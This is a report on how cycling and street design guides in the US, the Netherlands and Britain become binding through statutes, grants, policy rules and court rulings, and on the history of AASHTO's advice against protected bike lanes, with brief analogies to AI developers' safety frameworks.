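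NACTO has continued to ask for more than recognition, urging the transport department to incorporate both guides by reference (NACTO, 2023). It argued that the Green Book gives inadequate guidance for urban streets and should not be the only authorised source. Incorporation would also be harder to undo than recognition, because removing an incorporated guide takes a new rule, whereas FHWA has changed its list of recognised guides by updating guidance and a web page. FHWA notes on that page that its contents do not have the force of law, yet a city's right to choose a guide depends on what the agency recognises.

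FHWA has already dropped bike lanes from another list, its "Proven Safety Countermeasures", which covers measures shown to reduce crashes. NPR's *Bike lanes and speed cameras disappear from the DOT's list* (July 2026) reported that FHWA had quietly removed both bike lanes and speed cameras. FHWA described the change as part of a review to match the list to the administration's priorities. Stephanie Pollack, who ran the agency under President Biden, objected that such decisions should follow the evidence. The removal did not make bike lanes illegal or change the list of recognised design guides, but engineers could no longer cite this endorsement to persuade cautious colleagues.

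### How American cities adopt a guide

NACTO lists four ways in which cities have adopted its guides:

- The council passes an ordinance.
- The city includes the guide in an adopted plan or a larger manual, such as its transport plan.
- The chief engineer or a similar official issues a technical memorandum.
- The city cites the guide as the standard for one project, or for part of one.

NACTO's *The Infrastructure Bill Grants Cities More Control Over Street Design* supplies model wording for an ordinance and a memorandum, each declaring the guide the city's official design standard. NACTO recommends the memorandum as a fast method and advises every department involved in design decisions to sign it. An ordinance takes longer to adopt, but a new chief engineer cannot cancel it.

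The memorandum may also be weaker evidence of adoption under federal law. FHWA accepts "a variety of mechanisms" but says that adoption generally follows a deliberative process. Its examples are ordinances, resolutions, comprehensive plans, design guidelines and manuals. It neither mentions nor rules out an engineer's memorandum or a citation in a single project. A city that expects a dispute with its state would be safer with a council vote.

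California's transport department, Caltrans, endorsed both NACTO guides in an April 2014 memorandum. It told its staff and local agencies that they could refer to the guides when making design decisions. The endorsement did not make the guides a standard, because the state's Highway Design Manual remained in force.

The state legislature went further that September with a law, AB 1193. Until then, California cities had to follow Caltrans's minimum criteria for bikeways even on their own streets, and those criteria did not provide for protected lanes. AB 1193 gave Caltrans until the start of 2016 to write criteria for protected lanes. It also let cities use different criteria for bikeways if a qualified engineer approved them, the city adopted them by resolution at a public meeting, and they followed guidelines from a national association of public transport officials.

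NACTO and AASHTO both fit that description. The law does not require any city to use NACTO's guide, but a city that rejects Caltrans's criteria must follow a guide of this kind. Because the law describes the type of organisation and does not name an edition, a city can adopt a new edition without waiting for the legislature. Residents can still object at the public meeting.

Some of a guide's recommendations can remain optional after a city adopts it. A city that adopts NACTO's guide unchanged may still have a choice of widths for protected lanes. If the council wants every protected lane to meet the recommended width, it has to add that requirement itself.

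### How Dutch road authorities adopt CROW's guidelines

CROW has described some of its guidelines as though they were already binding. Oskam and Overes quote its 2011 handbook on road maintenance, in which CROW calls its guidelines the lower limit of responsible road management. CROW writes that authorities may make them stricter but are "not allowed" to make them less strict. CROW has no legal power to forbid this, and John Boender of CROW takes a more flexible view of design guidelines. In the same handbook, CROW also concedes that an adequate maintenance budget is "a utopia" and helps authorities decide which roads to repair first.

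Contracts give these guidelines some of the force that CROW cannot give them itself. CROW trains and certifies road inspectors, and the clients who hire inspectors usually require the certificate. The inspectors use CROW's handbooks to classify damage by severity and extent, and this classification determines what repair is needed and how soon. The road authority's governing body then decides whether to make the repair.

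An authority can also commit itself to a guide in a published rule, as the Dutch province of Noord-Brabant did in December 2023. Article 2.1 of its policy rule on provincial roads, the *Beleidsregel provinciale wegen Noord-Brabant*, commits the provincial executive to following CROW's guidelines in carrying out its legal duty of care for those roads. Article 3.1 extends the rule to cycle paths that form part of a provincial road. Under Dutch administrative law, an authority must follow its own policy rule unless special circumstances would make the result disproportionate for the people affected.

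The rule is mostly about maintenance. It requires the province to patrol its roads at least once a week, inspect them by CROW's handbooks and keep them at CROW's middling maintenance level, level B. It is less clear how far the rule governs the width of a new cycle path, because the duty of care it refers to is to maintain roads and protect interests such as traffic safety. The province also departs from CROW where it chooses. It follows CROW's guideline for treating icy roads but substitutes some rules of its own, including a limit of two and a half hours per preventive salting run.

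Article 2.1 refers to CROW's guidelines without giving titles, dates or editions. On its face, the province would have to follow a revised guideline as soon as CROW published it. US rules forbid this kind of automatic updating for the Green Book. It is less risky in Noord-Brabant, because the province has bound mainly itself and can amend the rule if CROW publishes something it dislikes. But being able to amend the rule also makes the province's commitment weaker than a duty imposed from outside.

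### Grants as a means of enforcement

The British government has tied funding to its guidance more directly. In July 2020 its Department for Transport published Local Transport Note 1/20 (LTN 1/20), a guide to cycle infrastructure. Councils in England set the design standards for their own roads and can build a lane that falls short of the note if they pay for it themselves. But the department said it would not fund cycling schemes that did not follow the note, and that it could ask for its money back if a council built something worse than promised.

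The note includes two scoring tools for checking this condition. The first rates a route on safety, directness, comfort and similar qualities. The department generally considers a scheme for funding only if it scores at least 70 per cent with no "critical fail", such as mixing cyclists with traffic that is too fast or heavy. The second rates each movement a cyclist can make through a junction as red, amber or green, and a scheme should have no reds. Unlike AASHTO's ranges, these tools give a reviewer a threshold, although scoring a street still takes judgement.

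In 2022 the government set up an agency, Active Travel England, to review designs and inspect finished schemes. A high score on a drawing is weak evidence that the finished scheme complies, because a council can alter the scheme during construction or after complaints from residents. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2023 that the department knew too little about what its past spending on walking and cycling had achieved. This finding shows why the government needed inspections as well as a guide, but not whether the grant condition works, because the spending included schemes from before the note.

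Grant conditions do not bind a council that does not want the grant. They would also have limited effect on frontier AI developers, which raise most of their money privately. A government that wanted to use its spending to enforce AI safety standards would probably have to require them of the developers it buys from.

A funder can also use its money to discourage bike lanes. In July 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to restrict federal grants for bike lanes that reduce the flow of motor traffic and to support the removal of lanes that add to congestion. Colon (2026), in *The Last Straw*, notes that the House committee's version of the next transport bill contained no language ending federal funding for bike lanes.

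That bill is still pending. The funding programmes in the 2021 act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended them only until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). After the November elections, campaigners asked House Democrats to abandon the committee's $580 billion bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, replied that there was no time to start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The right to choose a design guide does not expire with the funding, because Congress placed it in the permanent highway statute, but it would be much less useful to cities if federal grants for bike lanes ended.

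### Which rules apply to a protected bike lane on a city arterial?

Suppose a city wants to add a protected bike lane to an arterial street that it owns. The street is on the National Highway System and has a design speed of 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). It has four car lanes, each 12 feet (3.7 m) wide. Narrowing each to 10 feet (3.0 m) would free 8 feet (2.4 m), enough for a 5-foot bike lane and a 3-foot buffer on one side. The city has won a federal grant, which it receives directly.

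| Part of the street | Main document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Car lane width | Green Book, or NACTO's street guide if the state agrees | Yes, but at this speed a narrower lane needs no formal federal exception |
| Bike lane width | AASHTO's or NACTO's bikeway guide | Only if the state, the city or the grant agreement requires it |
| Width of the buffer and design of its kerb | AASHTO's or NACTO's bikeway guide | Only if the state, the city or the grant agreement requires it |
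| Painted lines and plastic posts in the buffer | MUTCD | Yes, where it uses "shall" |
| Traffic signals, including bicycle signals | MUTCD | Yes, where it uses "shall" |
| Kerb ramps | Americans with Disabilities Act and its existing standards | Yes |
| New or altered bus stops | PROWAG, the federal accessibility guidelines for streets | Yes |

If the city marks the buffer with paint and plastic posts, the MUTCD governs how those look and where they go. The manual doesn't cover a concrete kerb because, as NACTO reports, FHWA treats separated bike lanes as a geometric feature. The kerb is therefore subject to fewer binding federal rules than the paint and posts, even though it is more solid and protective.

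If a city wants a bicycle signal that the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices prohibits, it must ask the Federal Highway Administration for permission to experiment, even if it has adopted a recognised guide that recommends the design.

The rules for kerb ramps are the hardest to work out. Federal disability regulations require a city to provide ramps when it builds or alters a street with kerbs at its crossings. Existing standards, written mainly for buildings and their sites, limit how steep those ramps can be. PROWAG is more detailed, but on a city street like this one it is binding only at transit stops, although NACTO calls it the "de facto national accessibility standard" for streets.

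Suppose the state's design manual calls for 12-foot car lanes and the state refuses to let the city use NACTO's street guide. The city cannot overrule the state on this street, but it could ask for an exception under the state's procedures. It could also ask FHWA's division office how far the federal geometric standards apply. eCFR's *§ 625.3 Application* leaves that decision to the office for safety and traffic engineering projects with very little roadway work. Repainting the lanes might qualify, but rebuilding the kerbs probably would not.

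If the same street were off the National Highway System, the city could adopt NACTO's street guide and narrow the lanes without the state's consent. The MUTCD and the disability rules would still apply. The documents in the table would not require the city to build a bike lane in either case. On the National Highway System, designers must consider access for other modes of transport, including cycling, but the city can still decide against a bike lane.

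## What weight do courts give a street guide that no law requires?

A cyclist who crashes on a badly designed or maintained street may sue the road authority. The judge must decide how safe the street should have been. Legislation rarely gives a measurement, so both sides cite design guides as evidence. Dutch courts usually give CROW's guidelines weight but don't treat them as decisive. American courts also accept professional guidance as evidence of proper care. In California, a city can avoid liability for a design if a reasonable official could have approved it.

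### The Dutch test for a defective road

Under article 6:174 of the Dutch Civil Code, a road authority is liable for injury or damage if its road does not meet the standard one may expect of it in the circumstances and so endangers people or property. The victim has to prove that the road had a defect and that the defect caused the accident, but not that the authority was at fault. Yda Matthijssen's *Aansprakelijkheid in het algemeen en meer specifiek aansprakelijkheid van de wegbeheerder* (ANWB, 2008), a short guide to road authorities' liability, contrasts this strict liability with article 6:162, the general rule on wrongful acts, which requires proof of fault. Victims need article 6:162 when the road itself is sound, for example when they slip on spilled oil.

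The phrase "in the circumstances" leaves much to the judge. In 2010, the Dutch Supreme Court explained how to apply it in a case about a peat dyke at Wilnis. The dyke gave way one night in August 2003, and about 230,000 cubic metres of water ran into a residential area. The probable cause was drought, which had dried out the peat. Until then, experts had seen only high water and extreme rainfall as threats to such dykes. The municipality sued the water board that owned the dyke.

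*Opstalaansprakelijkheid bij dijkdoorbraak?* (Lindenbergh, 2011), a commentary that reprints the main passages of the judgment, describes how the courts disagreed over liability for a dyke breach. The district court rejected the claim because the dyke had met the demands of its time. The appeal court held the water board liable, reasoning that the law placed the risk of unknown dangers on the owner. The Supreme Court overturned that decision, holding that an owner does not guarantee safety and that judges must consider what science and technology could have revealed at the time.

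The Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the same test applies to road authorities. Oskam and Overes list the factors for a road:

- its nature and purpose, and any protective function it has
- its physical condition at the time of the accident
- the use that the authority should expect people to make of it
- how likely an accident is, and how serious the consequences could be
- whether precautions were possible, and how burdensome they would have been
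- the authority's freedom to set policy, and the money it had available.

Safety rules are important in this assessment, but the Supreme Court held that a structure can comply with them and still be defective. It did not make clear whether a road can break the rules and not be defective. Lower courts have had to decide that themselves, often in cases involving a CROW guideline.

### What Dutch courts did with CROW's guidelines in 35 cases

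Oskam and Overes found 35 published judgments on road authorities' liability in which CROW's guidelines came up, dating from April 2003 to February 2015. Motor vehicles were involved in 46 per cent of the cases, cyclists in 26 per cent and pedestrians in 23 per cent. The accidents included cyclists hitting bollards and a lorry tipping over on a roundabout.

Judges discussed the guidelines' legal status in only 37 per cent of the cases, often to point out that the guidelines had no basis in statute. Oskam and Overes could not tell what role the guideline had played in 43 per cent of the cases. In three quarters of the rest, or about 15 cases, the court gave the guideline weight without treating it as automatically decisive.

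A Leeuwarden case from 2005 is typical. A bus passenger was thrown from her seat when the bus went over a speed hump, and she hurt herself on landing. The court held that CROW's guidelines on speed humps should certainly count, but that departing from them did not prove the authority had taken too few precautions. It also considered the local traffic and how road users were likely to behave.

A few courts came closer to treating a guideline as law. In 2004 the appeal court in Den Bosch heard the case of a driver who had strayed partly onto the verge, steered back and hit an oncoming car. The municipality itself cited CROW's norm for the slope of the road. The court found that the slope exceeded the norm and concluded that the road fell below the legal standard in that respect.

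The Hague district court went further in 2009, after a motorist ran off a road that had sunk by 6 centimetres. CROW classed a dip of that size as serious, so the court presumed that the road had a dangerous defect. Such a presumption helps the victim because the authority then has to produce evidence against it. The court also rejected the authority's argument that an individual road user could not rely on CROW's guidelines, reasoning that they help to establish what a road user can expect of the authority. Oskam and Overes found no other judgment that presumed a defect from a breach.

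Courts have been more cautious with recommendations about design. In 2011 the Maastricht district court considered a cycle path 1.60 m wide. CROW's figure for the quietest one-way paths was 2.00 m. The court accepted that a 2.00 m path was comfortable and safe, but held that this did not in itself make a 1.60 m path unsafe.

The wording of the guideline helps explain the difference. CROW's maintenance handbooks classify damage as light, moderate or serious, so a judge can use them to decide how bad a road is. In 2011 a Rotterdam court referred to CROW's 3 cm threshold for a serious height difference in the case of a pedestrian who had twisted her ankle on a tilted paving slab. In 2018 a court in Noord-Holland used the same threshold to find in a road authority's favour, ruling that a slab raised 2 cm was not a defect. The recommended width of a cycle path describes a good path but does not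 set a width below which a path is dangerous.

A court that discounts a guideline has to properly explain why. In a case against the municipality of Deventer, an appeal court accepted that the road breached a CROW norm but held that the municipality had not broken any concrete norm. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2014 because it could not follow this reasoning.

Across all 35 judgments, the road authority was liable in 57 per cent. The road failed to meet the guideline in 51 per cent and met it in 29 per cent; in the other 20 per cent, the published judgment did not make this clear. These figures do not show that a breach leads to liability, because Oskam and Overes do not report how often authorities lost in each group. They found some authorities that lost despite complying and others that won without complying.

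The ANWB guide describes one case in which a road authority was held liable despite following a guideline. A woman stopped on the hard shoulder at night, climbed over the crash barrier to relieve herself, tripped over an unguarded concrete edge and fell 7 metres. The authority argued that the verge followed the guideline on safe verges and was not meant for such use. The appeal court found that people do climb over crash barriers, since drivers who break down are advised to wait behind them, and that the authority could easily have made the edge safe. The authority had to pay 85 per cent of her damages, and the court left the rest to her because she should have been more careful in the dark.

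The 35 judgments are a limited sample because they exclude settled disputes and unpublished judgments, and parties may be more likely to settle when the answer under a guideline is clear. Many of the cases also concern potholes, dips and loose slabs, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen to a city that built a new street to a poor design.

### Should a guideline count for more?

CROW's guidelines are private rules, so a Dutch judge can apply them only if a party raises them. But the Supreme Court has sometimes given private rules great weight when a statute uses open wording. In 2001 it held that a hospital had failed in its duty to a patient by not following its own protocol. This precedent may interest AI developers, who also write their own safety frameworks. In 2014 the court similarly held that an insurer that broke the insurers' code of conduct by having a customer spied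 on had, in principle, unlawfully invaded the customer's privacy.

In a 2011 case about filming with a hidden camera, the court gave less weight to the Dutch press council's guidelines, saying they will usually count but need not be decisive. Oskam and Overes conclude from these cases and the legal literature that the weight of a private rule depends on its purpose, its content, how widely the people concerned support it, whether they had a say in it, and how closely it fits the statute.

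By these measures CROW's guidelines have a strong claim to support and participation, because CROW and the sector agree on them. They fit the statute less well because, as CROW told Oskam and Overes, its maintenance system deals more with the technical state of the road than with how safe road users expect it to be. The two lawyers therefore want courts to use the guidelines mainly to judge the road's physical condition, and to weigh everything else separately. This also leaves room for a road authority that had good reasons to depart from a guideline.

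The disadvantage is that neither side can easily predict the result. With a fixed rule, authorities would know what to build and victims would know whether to sue. CROW says its guidelines become binding only when legislation or policy documents refer to them, so authorities could create some of that certainty themselves. For example, a victim of an accident in Provincie Noord-Brabant could point to the province's published commitment to follow CROW.

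Even a clear breach does not help a victim who cannot prove how the accident happened. In the most recent of the 35 cases, a pedestrian with a walking stick and a dog caught her shoe on a protruding cobblestone in Maastricht. Her expert rated the street's unevenness as serious under CROW's handbook. The court held that CROW's norms could play a part but not be decisive, and rejected her claim because she could not say which stone had tripped her.

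### Why is common practice not a complete defence in the United States?

American negligence law requires people to be as careful as a reasonable person would be in their position. Courts call this the standard of care, and they treat what others in the same trade normally do as evidence of it. A defendant who followed normal practice has a good argument but may still lose.

The leading case concerns two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey while towing from Virginia to New York in March 1928. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) recorded the trial judge's finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers. With radios, they could have heard the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. In a summary for law students, also titled *The T.J. Hooper*, Petersen adds that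 four other tugs in the area had radios, received the warnings and anchored safely.

Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the finding against the tugs. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the final say. He added that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

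If common practice were a complete defence, an industry could lower its own legal duties by doing very little, with or without an agreement to do so. This concern also applies to AASHTO, because the state departments that approve its guides are the ones people sue when a road proves dangerous. But a judge or jury usually knows less about road design than the engineers do, and after a fatal accident almost any missing precaution can look obvious.

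American road authorities that followed accepted guidance are in a strong legal position. According to the National Academies' *Addressing Liability Issues of Proactive Safety Improvements* (2026), a legal digest for state transport departments, courts as a general rule judge whether a road is reasonably safe by the guidance that the profession generally accepted when an engineer approved the plans, or when construction took place if that was much later. Arizona has put a similar defence into statute.

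New guidance therefore does not make every older road legally unsafe. The digest reports that many states require an authority to repair a road that has deteriorated into a known hazard, or to warn people if the repair will take time. These states do not require it to improve a sound road whenever a better design appears. Without this limit, a committee that recommended a safer design would expose its members to claims over every road they had already built, and might hesitate to publish.

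The Dutch test protects older designs less because courts assess the road, and what engineers knew, as of the time of the accident. CROW-Fietsberaad raised its minimum width for cycle paths in 2022, and future claimants can cite the new figure even against older paths, although the Maastricht ruling suggests that the figure alone would not win them the case.

### How does design immunity protect a city?

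California law lets people sue a public body over a dangerous condition on its property. They can win if an employee negligently created the danger, or if the body knew or should have known of it in time to act. Section 830.6 of the state's Government Code gives the body a defence called design immunity. It must show that:

- the design caused the accident
- someone with the authority to do so approved the design before construction
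- substantial evidence supports the view that the design was reasonable.

A judge, not a jury, decides whether there is enough evidence that the design was reasonable. This is meant to stop juries from reopening choices that officials made between competing risks and needs.

The defence partly succeeded in a case about a missing bike lane. In March 2016 Jonathan Tansavatdi was cycling downhill on Hawthorne Boulevard in Rancho Palos Verdes, a city near Los Angeles. The boulevard's bike lane stopped for one block, where the city had kept parking spaces for a park. At the end of the block, Tansavatdi rode straight ahead from a right-turn lane as an 80-foot (24 m) lorry turned right across his path. He died in the collision, and his mother sued the city.

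The city submitted its plans for the 2009 repaving of the boulevard, which its director of public works had signed. They showed bike lanes on other blocks but none on this one. A traffic engineer testified for the city that the plans complied with the applicable guidelines, under which bike-lane markings should stop at least 100 feet (30 m) before a right-turn lane. There had been no other serious collision at the junction between 2006 and 2017. The mother's expert replied that cyclists reached the junction at high speed because of the slope, and that a bike lane should have led them to the left of the turning traffic.

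In *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* (2021), the California Court of Appeal granted the city immunity for leaving out the bike lane. Although another engineer disagreed, the city only needed evidence that a reasonable official could have approved the plans, so the judges did not have to decide which expert was right.

The guidelines helped the city, but it might have won without them. The court said that approval by a competent professional can be sufficient evidence that a design is reasonable. It also cited an earlier ruling that the official who approves a plan need not have known the relevant design standards. A city that departs from a guide can therefore obtain immunity if a qualified engineer will defend the design. But the city must have an approved plan, even if what it builds follows the guide closely.

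The mother had also argued that the city should have warned cyclists about the danger. The city appealed to the state's highest court, claiming that immunity for a design must also cover a failure to warn of its dangers. Justice Groban (2023), writing for a unanimous court in *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes*, rejected this claim. Even the best design engineers can manage may leave dangers that a sign could reduce. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the junction was dangerous or whether its existing signs were adequate.

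Cities can also lose the immunity if a change in physical conditions makes the design dangerous. Groban quoted a 1972 judgment that a public body "may not, ostrich-like, hide its head in the blueprints". Since 1979 the statute has given public bodies a reasonable time to find the money and fix the problem. If they cannot afford to, they keep the immunity as long as they make reasonable attempts to warn people.

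These rules protect design decisions, so they do not cover a pothole that a city has neglected to fill. They are California law, and other states have their own immunities.

### Do engineers follow guides because they fear being sued?

Campaigners for safer streets often claim that engineers treat guides as rules because they fear lawsuits. If so, a guide could govern what cities build even where no law requires them to follow it.

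Some lawyers and officials share this view. In *Liability Aspects of Bikeways*, an older National Academies legal digest for American transport agencies, Thomas warned that worries about liability might discourage cycling projects. In a survey for the digest, North Carolina's transport department advised agencies to follow nationally accepted guidelines because departures could lead to claims. Transportation for America's *We'd get sued* says campaigners struggle to persuade engineers who fear legal risk to depart from their usual standards. Streetsblog's *Would Gender Balance in the Engineering World Benefit Cycling in the U.S.?* (2013) reported that more conservative engineering departments hesitated to use designs AASHTO had not endorsed.

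These sources show that people in the field take the claim seriously, but none measured how often fear of a lawsuit changed a design. Streetsblog also reported that 32 American cities already had protected bike lanes, which AASHTO's guide at the time did not include, so many engineers had evidently been willing to go beyond the guide.

The surveys and interviews offer other explanations:

- *Barriers to Implementation of Unconventional Intersection Designs*, a survey of transport professionals, found that they and politicians were reluctant to try nonstandard designs and wanted proof that a design would work.
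- For National Academies' *Design Options to Reduce Conflicts* (2024), researchers interviewed practitioners about bicycle treatments at junctions. All of them said that their agencies consulted national guidance, most often NACTO's and then AASHTO's. Some needed more detail than the guides gave, which suggests that they were looking for technical help.
- The Dutch road authorities that departed from CROW's guidelines in the 2005 survey put it down to the site, politics or money.

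An engineer who wants proof that a design works may also be thinking about how it would look in court, so the two motives are hard to separate. The survey that came closest to asking about liability, part of the 2026 digest, went to lawyers at 44 state transport departments. Only four replied, and the questions were mainly about crash data.

Claims over bikeway accidents can cost a city little. In the survey for Thomas's digest, Phoenix, Arizona, reported six such claims that it had resolved since 1996. It paid nothing on three and settled the others for $75,000, $25,000 and $8,000. One city's record doesn't show what a death or serious injury might cost elsewhere, and an engineer may dread testifying even if the city's insurer pays. But the agencies surveyed mainly recommended better maintenance to prevent claims, which suggests that they saw unfamiliar designs as a lesser problem.

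Guides also leave room for professional judgement, which the law often protects. Transportation for America argues that a narrower car lane should be as defensible as any other design if the engineer consulted the guidelines, documented the reasons and obtained approval. VTA's *Tort Liability*, from a transport agency in California's Santa Clara Valley, likewise advises designers who depart from published guidelines to document their judgement, have it approved and keep the records. Tansavatdi's case supports this advice, at least in California.

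Fear of liability has had a clearer effect on how agencies write their guides. The National Academies digest recommends "liability neutral" language, which avoids creating duties or implying that existing roads are unsafe. Its model disclaimer states that a document "is not a legal standard, nor is it a policy". Its researchers found public documents in seven states that recognised the technique. The lawyers who replied to the survey warned that words such as "hazardous" and "slippery" could persuade a jury that a road was unsafe, but none could point to a court decision in which neutral wording had made a difference.

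Such wording preserves flexibility but can make a guide less useful. Engineers need to know which designs are dangerous, and an agency that avoids the word "dangerous" for legal reasons may not tell them plainly enough.

The legal pressure to follow a guide is real but limited. An engineer who follows one has evidence ready if someone sues, while an engineer who departs from it has to create that evidence by recording reasons and getting approval. In a busy department, the extra work may be enough to make the guide the default. The pressure gives engineers much less reason to choose the guide's better options, because a lane built to AASHTO's minimum width also follows the guide.

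## What happened when the American bicycle guide was wrong?

Engineers who treat a guide as the default also copy its mistakes. In 1981 AASHTO advised American engineers never to put a bike lane between parked cars and the kerb, and it repeated the advice in the next two editions of its guide. It cited no crash research for this in 1981, and it did not fully endorse protected lanes until December 2024. The advice had some basis, because protected lanes can make collisions with turning cars more likely. But AASHTO ruled the design out when designers could have worked on that problem.

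The fullest history is *A Historical Perspective on the AASHTO Guide for the Development of Bicycle Facilities*, by Schultheiss, Sanders and Toole. All three worked for Toole Design, which drafted the 2012 edition of the guide and was lead author of the 2024 edition. In the preface to the 2024 edition, AASHTO refers readers to their paper and thanks Schultheiss. The firm had an interest in showing that the old guide was mistaken, but its staff interviewed the engineer who prepared the 1981 edition, and much of their evidence about the guide's critics comes from the critics' own writings.

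Lusk, Morency and colleagues (2013), in *Bicycle Guidelines and Crash Rates on Cycle Tracks in the United States*, compared the wording and references of the guide's editions from 1974 to 1999 and also found little research behind AASHTO's advice. However, they too favour protected lanes, which they call cycle tracks.

### What AASHTO recommended in 1974

Cycling grew quickly in the United States in the early 1970s, and so did cyclist deaths. More than 1,100 cyclists died on public highways in 1972, over twice as many as ten years earlier. Residents asked for bike lanes, but transport officials had no reliable guidance on how to build them.

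Davis, a university city in California, had already started building bicycle lanes. Campaigners who knew of Dutch cycle paths began lobbying the council in 1963, and by 1972 the city had a connected network. It tried painted lanes, lanes between parked cars and the kerb, and lanes at sidewalk level.

The engineering firm DeLeuw Cather studied the network in 1972. According to Schultheiss and colleagues, it found that cyclists and drivers both preferred streets with bike lanes, and that few collisions between bicycles and cars happened in the lanes. But the protected lanes had problems. Parked cars hid cyclists from drivers at junctions and driveways, people getting out of cars stepped into the lane, and nobody cleared away the debris.

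One protected lane, a single block of Sycamore Street, carried more than 550 cyclists an hour at busy times and had seven collisions in two years. Its crash rate per mile was lower than the other facilities' in the study, but one block is too small a sample to prove much. DeLeuw Cather recommended separate signals for bicycles at one junction, less parking near driveways, and more protected lanes. The city made none of these changes and later replaced the protected lanes with painted ones.

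Also in 1972, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles published guidelines that endorsed protected lanes and cited 68 references. Based on European studies, they expected the lanes to reduce crashes overall but thought some junctions would need extra measures.

AASHTO drew on both documents for its first bicycle guide in 1974. The guide listed conditions that would justify a bike lane: more than 2,000 motor vehicles a day, more than 200 bicycles a day, and traffic faster than 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). It described a protected lane, with parked cars and wheel stops between cyclists and traffic, and a junction layout that engineers now call a protected intersection. But it preferred painted lanes, on the grounds that barriers could endanger cyclists and obstruct snow clearance.

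AASHTO's 1974 guide showed engineers how to build protected lanes but advised them to choose painted ones, so AASHTO was only partly right when it presented its 2024 edition as a return to the ideas of 1974. Schultheiss and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They list protected lanes as a "recommended treatment" in a table but explain in their text that AASHTO preferred painted lanes. Lusk and colleagues class the 1974 guide as not endorsing protected lanes.

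### How vehicular cycling entered the guide

A model traffic code from 1944 required cyclists to use a path beside the road if there was one. In the 1970s some cities passed similar rules, and some of the paths were just narrow sidewalks. One of these cities was Palo Alto, California, where John Forester, an engineer and amateur racing cyclist, objected to being sent onto a sidewalk with pedestrians.

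Forester developed a philosophy called vehicular cycling, in which cyclists ride on the road and follow the same rules as drivers. To turn left, for example, a cyclist merges across the traffic lanes, as a driver would. Forester argued that bike lanes would lead to more collisions with turning cars and opening doors, and weaken cyclists' right to use the road.

Forester tested the sidewalk route by riding along it at road speed and trying to turn left across all the traffic lanes. He concluded that such paths were "about 1,000 times more dangerous" than the road. One ride by one person cannot support that figure, and most people on a sidewalk would not ride that fast or turn that way.

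Forester's supporters remember the episode differently. *Requiem for a Heavyweight*, an obituary from CyclingSavvy, describes how its writer dreamed of paths beside every favourite road until reading Forester's account of Palo Alto. The writer concluded that a well-meant intervention can be "far worse than leaving well enough alone". CABO, the California cyclists' association that Forester helped to found, argues that national policy gets cyclists out of the way for motorists' convenience. Schultheiss and colleagues concede that vehicular cyclists had many worries that any frequent cyclist would share, and that badly planned sidewalk routes made their case more believable.

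Forester influenced national guidance through a California state committee that wrote a bicycle guide between 1975 and 1978. As president of the cyclists' association, he appointed his colleague John Finley Scott to represent cyclists on the committee. Forester later estimated that he had written about half the committee's paperwork himself. He also acknowledged that some cyclists had wanted bikeways, so the committee heard mainly from one side of a divided group.

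The guide that Caltrans, the state transport department, published in 1978 drew mainly on Forester's own handbook and a paper by Harold Munn, a Caltrans engineer who thought that separating cyclists was impractical because roads had to put motor traffic first. Forester wanted cyclists on the road as a matter of right, while Munn saw no realistic alternative, but both views supported the same design advice. Caltrans advised against protected lanes and gave no traffic speeds or volumes at which cyclists should have their own space.

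Richard Lemieux, who managed FHWA's bicycle programme, then prepared AASHTO's 1981 edition, starting from the California guide and a 1977 FHWA report. When Schultheiss and colleagues interviewed him decades later, Lemieux did not recall the 1974 guide, but he remembered Forester sending over half the public comments on the draft. He also recalled considering them all and making many changes in response.

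The figure depends on one man's memory, but nothing in the account suggests bad faith. Lemieux did what an official is supposed to do in a public consultation. But one determined person had written most of the replies, and people who might have started cycling if they had a protected lane were unlikely to comment on an engineering manual.

In 1973 John Hilten, a federal transport official, asked whether bikeways should serve a few people riding fast over long distances or as many people as possible on short trips. In the 1981 edition of its guide, AASHTO in effect chose the fast riders. It dropped the traffic thresholds and raised the desirable design speed from 15 to 30 miles per hour (24 to 48 km/h). Forester had argued that anything slower would not attract serious cyclists, though cyclists in Davis had averaged 10 to 11 miles per hour on the flat.

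In the section reprinted in *AASHTO Guide for Development of New Bicycle Facilities 1981, on bike lanes*, AASHTO advised that painted lanes could improve conditions and give cyclists more confidence. But it gave three reasons against a lane behind parked cars: car doors would open into it, drivers would not see cyclists well at junctions and driveways, and cyclists could not turn left. It concluded that "this placement should never be considered".

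The first reason, about car doors, also applies to painted lanes. Lusk and colleagues argue that it applies more strongly to them, because a painted lane usually runs along the drivers' side of parked cars, and every car has a driver while many have no passenger. The second reason, about junctions, was sound, and junctions still worry engineers. The third, about left turns, is the weakest, because AASHTO's own 1974 guide had recommended a marked space where cyclists could wait and turn left in two stages, and the Dutch already had similar designs.

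### Why did the advice last so long?

| Edition | Advice on protected lanes | When to separate cyclists from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Described, but painted lanes preferred | Bike lane above set traffic speeds and volumes |
| 1981 | Ruled out behind parked cars | No figures |
| 1991 | Ruled out, with a new section against paths beside roads | No figures |
| 1999 | Ruled out | No figures, but consider riders' preferences |
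| 2012 | Discussed only as one-way paths beside the road | Table of speeds and volumes |
| 2024 | Recommended, with detailed designs | Table of speeds and volumes |

AASHTO's advice against bike lanes behind parked cars lasted largely because AASHTO copied it from one edition of its guide to the next. The sentence appeared in 1981, 1991 and 1999 with only small changes. In 1991 AASHTO softened "hazards" to "obstacles" and "should never be considered" to "should not be considered", and in 1999 it put "never" back. Lusk and colleagues found no references in the 1981 edition, 13 in the 1991 edition and 15 in the 1999 edition. Only one reference in each of the later two was a piece of research.

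AASHTO also copied nine objections to paths beside roads from the 1978 California guide into its 1991 guide, and by 2012 it had expanded the list to fourteen. Reusing text saves committees work and keeps advice stable for users. It also makes a claim look better established than it is, because a reader who sees the same claim in three editions may assume someone checked it each time.

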